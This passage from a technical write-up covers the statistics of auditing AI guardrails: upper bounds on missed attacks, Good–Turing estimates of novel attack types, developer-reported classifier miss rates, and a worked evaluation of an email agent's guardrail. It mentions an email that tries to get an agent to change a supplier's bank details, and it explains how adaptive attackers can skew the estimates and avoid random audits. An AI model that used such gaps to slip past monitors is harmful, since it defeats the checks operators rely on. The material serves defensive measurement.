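Suppose a system caught 900 attacks last month and allowed 1,000,000 inputs, and auditors checked 3,000 of the allowed inputs without finding an attack. Up to about 1,000 attacks (0.1% of the allowed inputs) could still have got through. If there had been more, an audit of this size would have found one at least 95% of the time. The system's recall, the share of all attacks that it caught, could therefore be as low as 900 in 1,900, or 47%.

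| Allowed inputs checked | Attacks found | Attacks that may have got through, at 95% confidence | Lowest recall if the system caught 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | about 1,000 | 47% |
| 3,000 | 1 | about 1,600 | 36% |
| 30,000 | 0 | about 100 | 90% |

These figures are upper limits, not estimates, because an audit would also find nothing if no attack had got through. But showing that recall is at least 90% takes 30,000 checks that all find no attack, or 1,000 hours of work at two minutes each.

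The limit holds only if auditors are equally likely to select any allowed input, including those the system allowed after an abstention. Auditors who focus on suspicious inputs, as Cisco's reviewers do, will probably find more misses per hour, but they learn little about how many misses remain among the other inputs.

The limit also depends on auditors recognising the attacks they examine. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to about 2,000 and recall could be as low as 31%. The email asking an agent to change a supplier's bank details might well fool them. They are also unlikely to see it, since a single attack among a million allowed inputs has a 0.3% chance of being in a sample of 3,000. Random audits are good for estimating the maximum number of missed attacks but poor at finding a rare one that does great damage.

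The same formula applies to false alarms. Yamamoto and Katsurai's rules raised none on 281 harmless communications, which gives an upper limit of 1.1% on the false alarm rate at 95% confidence. Strictly, this limit assumes a random sample, but Yamamoto and Katsurai chose theirs to represent different devices and request methods.

### The chance that the next attack is of a new type

An operator may also want to know how often to expect an attack of a type nobody has recorded. The Good–Turing estimate answers this kind of question from past observations. According to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), it goes back to work by Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, in the 1940s. The estimate is

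chance that the next observation is of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of observations.

Suppose analysts have sorted 200 attacks into types, and 12 of the types have appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next attack is of a new type is 12/200, or 6%. This estimate is sensible because exactly 12 of the 200 attacks have a type that doesn't appear among the other 199, so each of those 12 would have been new if it had come last.

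*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee for this estimate. With N independent observations, its error is at most

1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/N)

with probability at least 1 − γ. For γ = 5%, that is about 36 percentage points with 200 attacks and 5 points with 10,000. The actual error will often be much smaller, but on 200 attacks the guarantee alone says little.

An attack type that has appeared only once or twice may be nearly as hard to detect as a new one. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to estimate how often a system will meet situations with fewer than a chosen number of past examples, and suggests using this estimate to decide when the system should abstain.

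All of this assumes that attacks are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and an adaptive attacker has good reason to break that assumption. Once a detector blocks the known types, the attacker may switch to a new one, so the chance that the next attack is new could be close to 100% regardless of the past record. An attacker can also lower the estimate of that chance from 6% to 0.6% by sending 1,800 copies of a familiar attack.

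The record is biased because it contains only attacks that someone noticed. A type that the detector never catches and nobody reports adds nothing to the count. The estimate also depends on how analysts define a type. It is 100% if they treat every attack as its own type and zero if they group all attacks into one. The estimate is therefore most useful for tracking a stable stream of mostly automated attacks that analysts sort the same way each month.

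### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Developers can count missed attacks on labelled tests, but they don't always publish results that let readers work out how many there were. Three OpenAI documents differ considerably in this respect.

| Document | Published result | Miss rate that follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Report on gpt-oss-safeguard, October 2025 | F1 score of 82.9% on a moderation test | Anywhere from 0% to 29% |
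| System card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, April 2026 | 27 of 685 violating images undetected in standard mode, 58 of 464 in thinking mode | 3.9% and 12.5% |
| System card for GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Outside testers found that it refused 82.9% of the requests they had marked for refusal | At most 17.1% |

OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a classifier that applies whatever written policy it receives. An F1 score alone doesn't determine the miss rate. A score of 82.9% could mean that the classifier caught every violation but 29% of its alarms were false, or that it missed 29% of violations and raised no false alarms. On ToxicChat, a second test set, the larger version scored 79.3%, so it may have missed up to 34% of violations. OpenAI discloses that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better.

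OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) is much clearer. OpenAI used prompts designed to produce images that break its policies, had a model judge the results, and counted how many of the violating images its filters would have caught.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images judged to break the policy | 685 | 464 |
| Of those, undetected by any filter | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
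| "Safe output", as a share of all images | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The two modes have almost the same "safe output" figure, yet the filters missed violating images about three times as often in thinking mode. Thinking mode produced far fewer violating images, which made up for the weaker filtering. The 99% therefore measures how the whole system did on these prompts. Someone who wanted to use the same filters with another image generator would need the filters' miss rate. Neither figure includes violating images that the judging model failed to recognise.

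OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a general-purpose model with several layers of safeguards. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, found that the safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio had marked for refusal, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. Not all of the 17.1% it failed to refuse are serious misses, because SecureBio noted when testing the earlier model that unrefused answers vary in risk.

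OpenAI also tested jailbreaks against the model without its other safeguards, taking half the prompts from an attacking model whose prompts had not appeared in training. This is a good design, but the card combines the results for the two halves instead of reporting them separately. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts overall, so its refusal rate on those from the new attacker could be anywhere from 83%, if it refused every prompt from the familiar attacker, to 100%.

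OpenAI also describes a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor may miss such behaviour, and that harm can occur before it intervenes. The warning is useful but doesn't help an operator estimate how often either happens.

Anthropic reported one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts against its two-stage classifier. This rate per attempt is useful for comparing designs that face the same testers, but it looks tiny partly because most attempts are poor. It doesn't measure the share of competent attacks that succeed.

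Buyers of other classifiers may get less information than this. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* discusses tools that detect images of child sexual abuse. Some vendors train their tools on real abuse images, while others combine substitute signals such as nudity and apparent age, which can miss images where the child's face isn't visible. According to the article, an engineer comparing these tools typically can't find out which method a vendor uses or how often the tool misses AI-generated images.

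### A complete report

Suppose a company runs a guardrail for an AI agent that handles email. When the guardrail abstains, it refers the input to a reviewer and blocks it if nobody reviews it within an hour. The company froze the guardrail on 1 March. Evaluators then tested it on 1,000 attacks of known types, 200 attacks of types absent from its training data and rules, and 10,000 ordinary inputs.

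| | Known attacks | Novel attacks | Ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 940 | 70 | 40 |
| Passed | 20 | 60 | 9,760 |
| Referred, then blocked | 36 | 49 | 10 |
| Referred, then allowed | 4 | 21 | 190 |
| Coverage | 96% | 65% | 98% |
| Missed by the whole system | 24 (2.4%) | 81 (40.5%) | |
| False alarms | | | 50 (0.5%) |

The combined miss rate is 105 in 1,200, or 8.8%, but the report gives the two separate rates first because the combined rate depends on how many attacks of each kind the evaluators included. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate on novel attacks is 34% to 47%. This range accounts only for chance in which attacks of these types the evaluators chose, so the miss rate on other new types could be higher.

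The company's rule generator received 40 new attacks and issued rules for 30 of them (75% coverage). For each attack, evaluators wrote five variants that the generator never saw. The rules caught 110 of the 150 variants of attacks with a rule (73%), or 55% of all 200 variants. They flagged 3 of 10,000 ordinary inputs. The report lists the ten attacks without a rule and the reason for each. Four looked the same as ordinary requests, and the generator ran out of attempts on the other six.

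In live traffic during March, the system caught 900 attacks and allowed 1,000,000 inputs. Auditors checked 30,000 of the allowed inputs at random and found two attacks. This suggests that about 67 attacks got through, with an upper limit of about 210 at 95% confidence. Recall was therefore about 93%, with a lower limit of 81%. To test the auditors, the company had hidden 50 known attacks in their sample, and they recognised 45. Correcting for the attacks that auditors miss raises the upper limit on missed attacks to about 230 and reduces the lower limit on recall to 79%. Recall is higher in live traffic than on the novel test attacks, probably because most real attacks in March were of known types.

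Of the 900 attacks caught, 18 were the only example of their type, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next recorded attack will be of a new type is 2%, provided attackers don't change their methods. After the test, the company wrote 12 rules for the novel attacks that got through. The April report will count those 200 attacks as known, and the evaluators are collecting new attacks.
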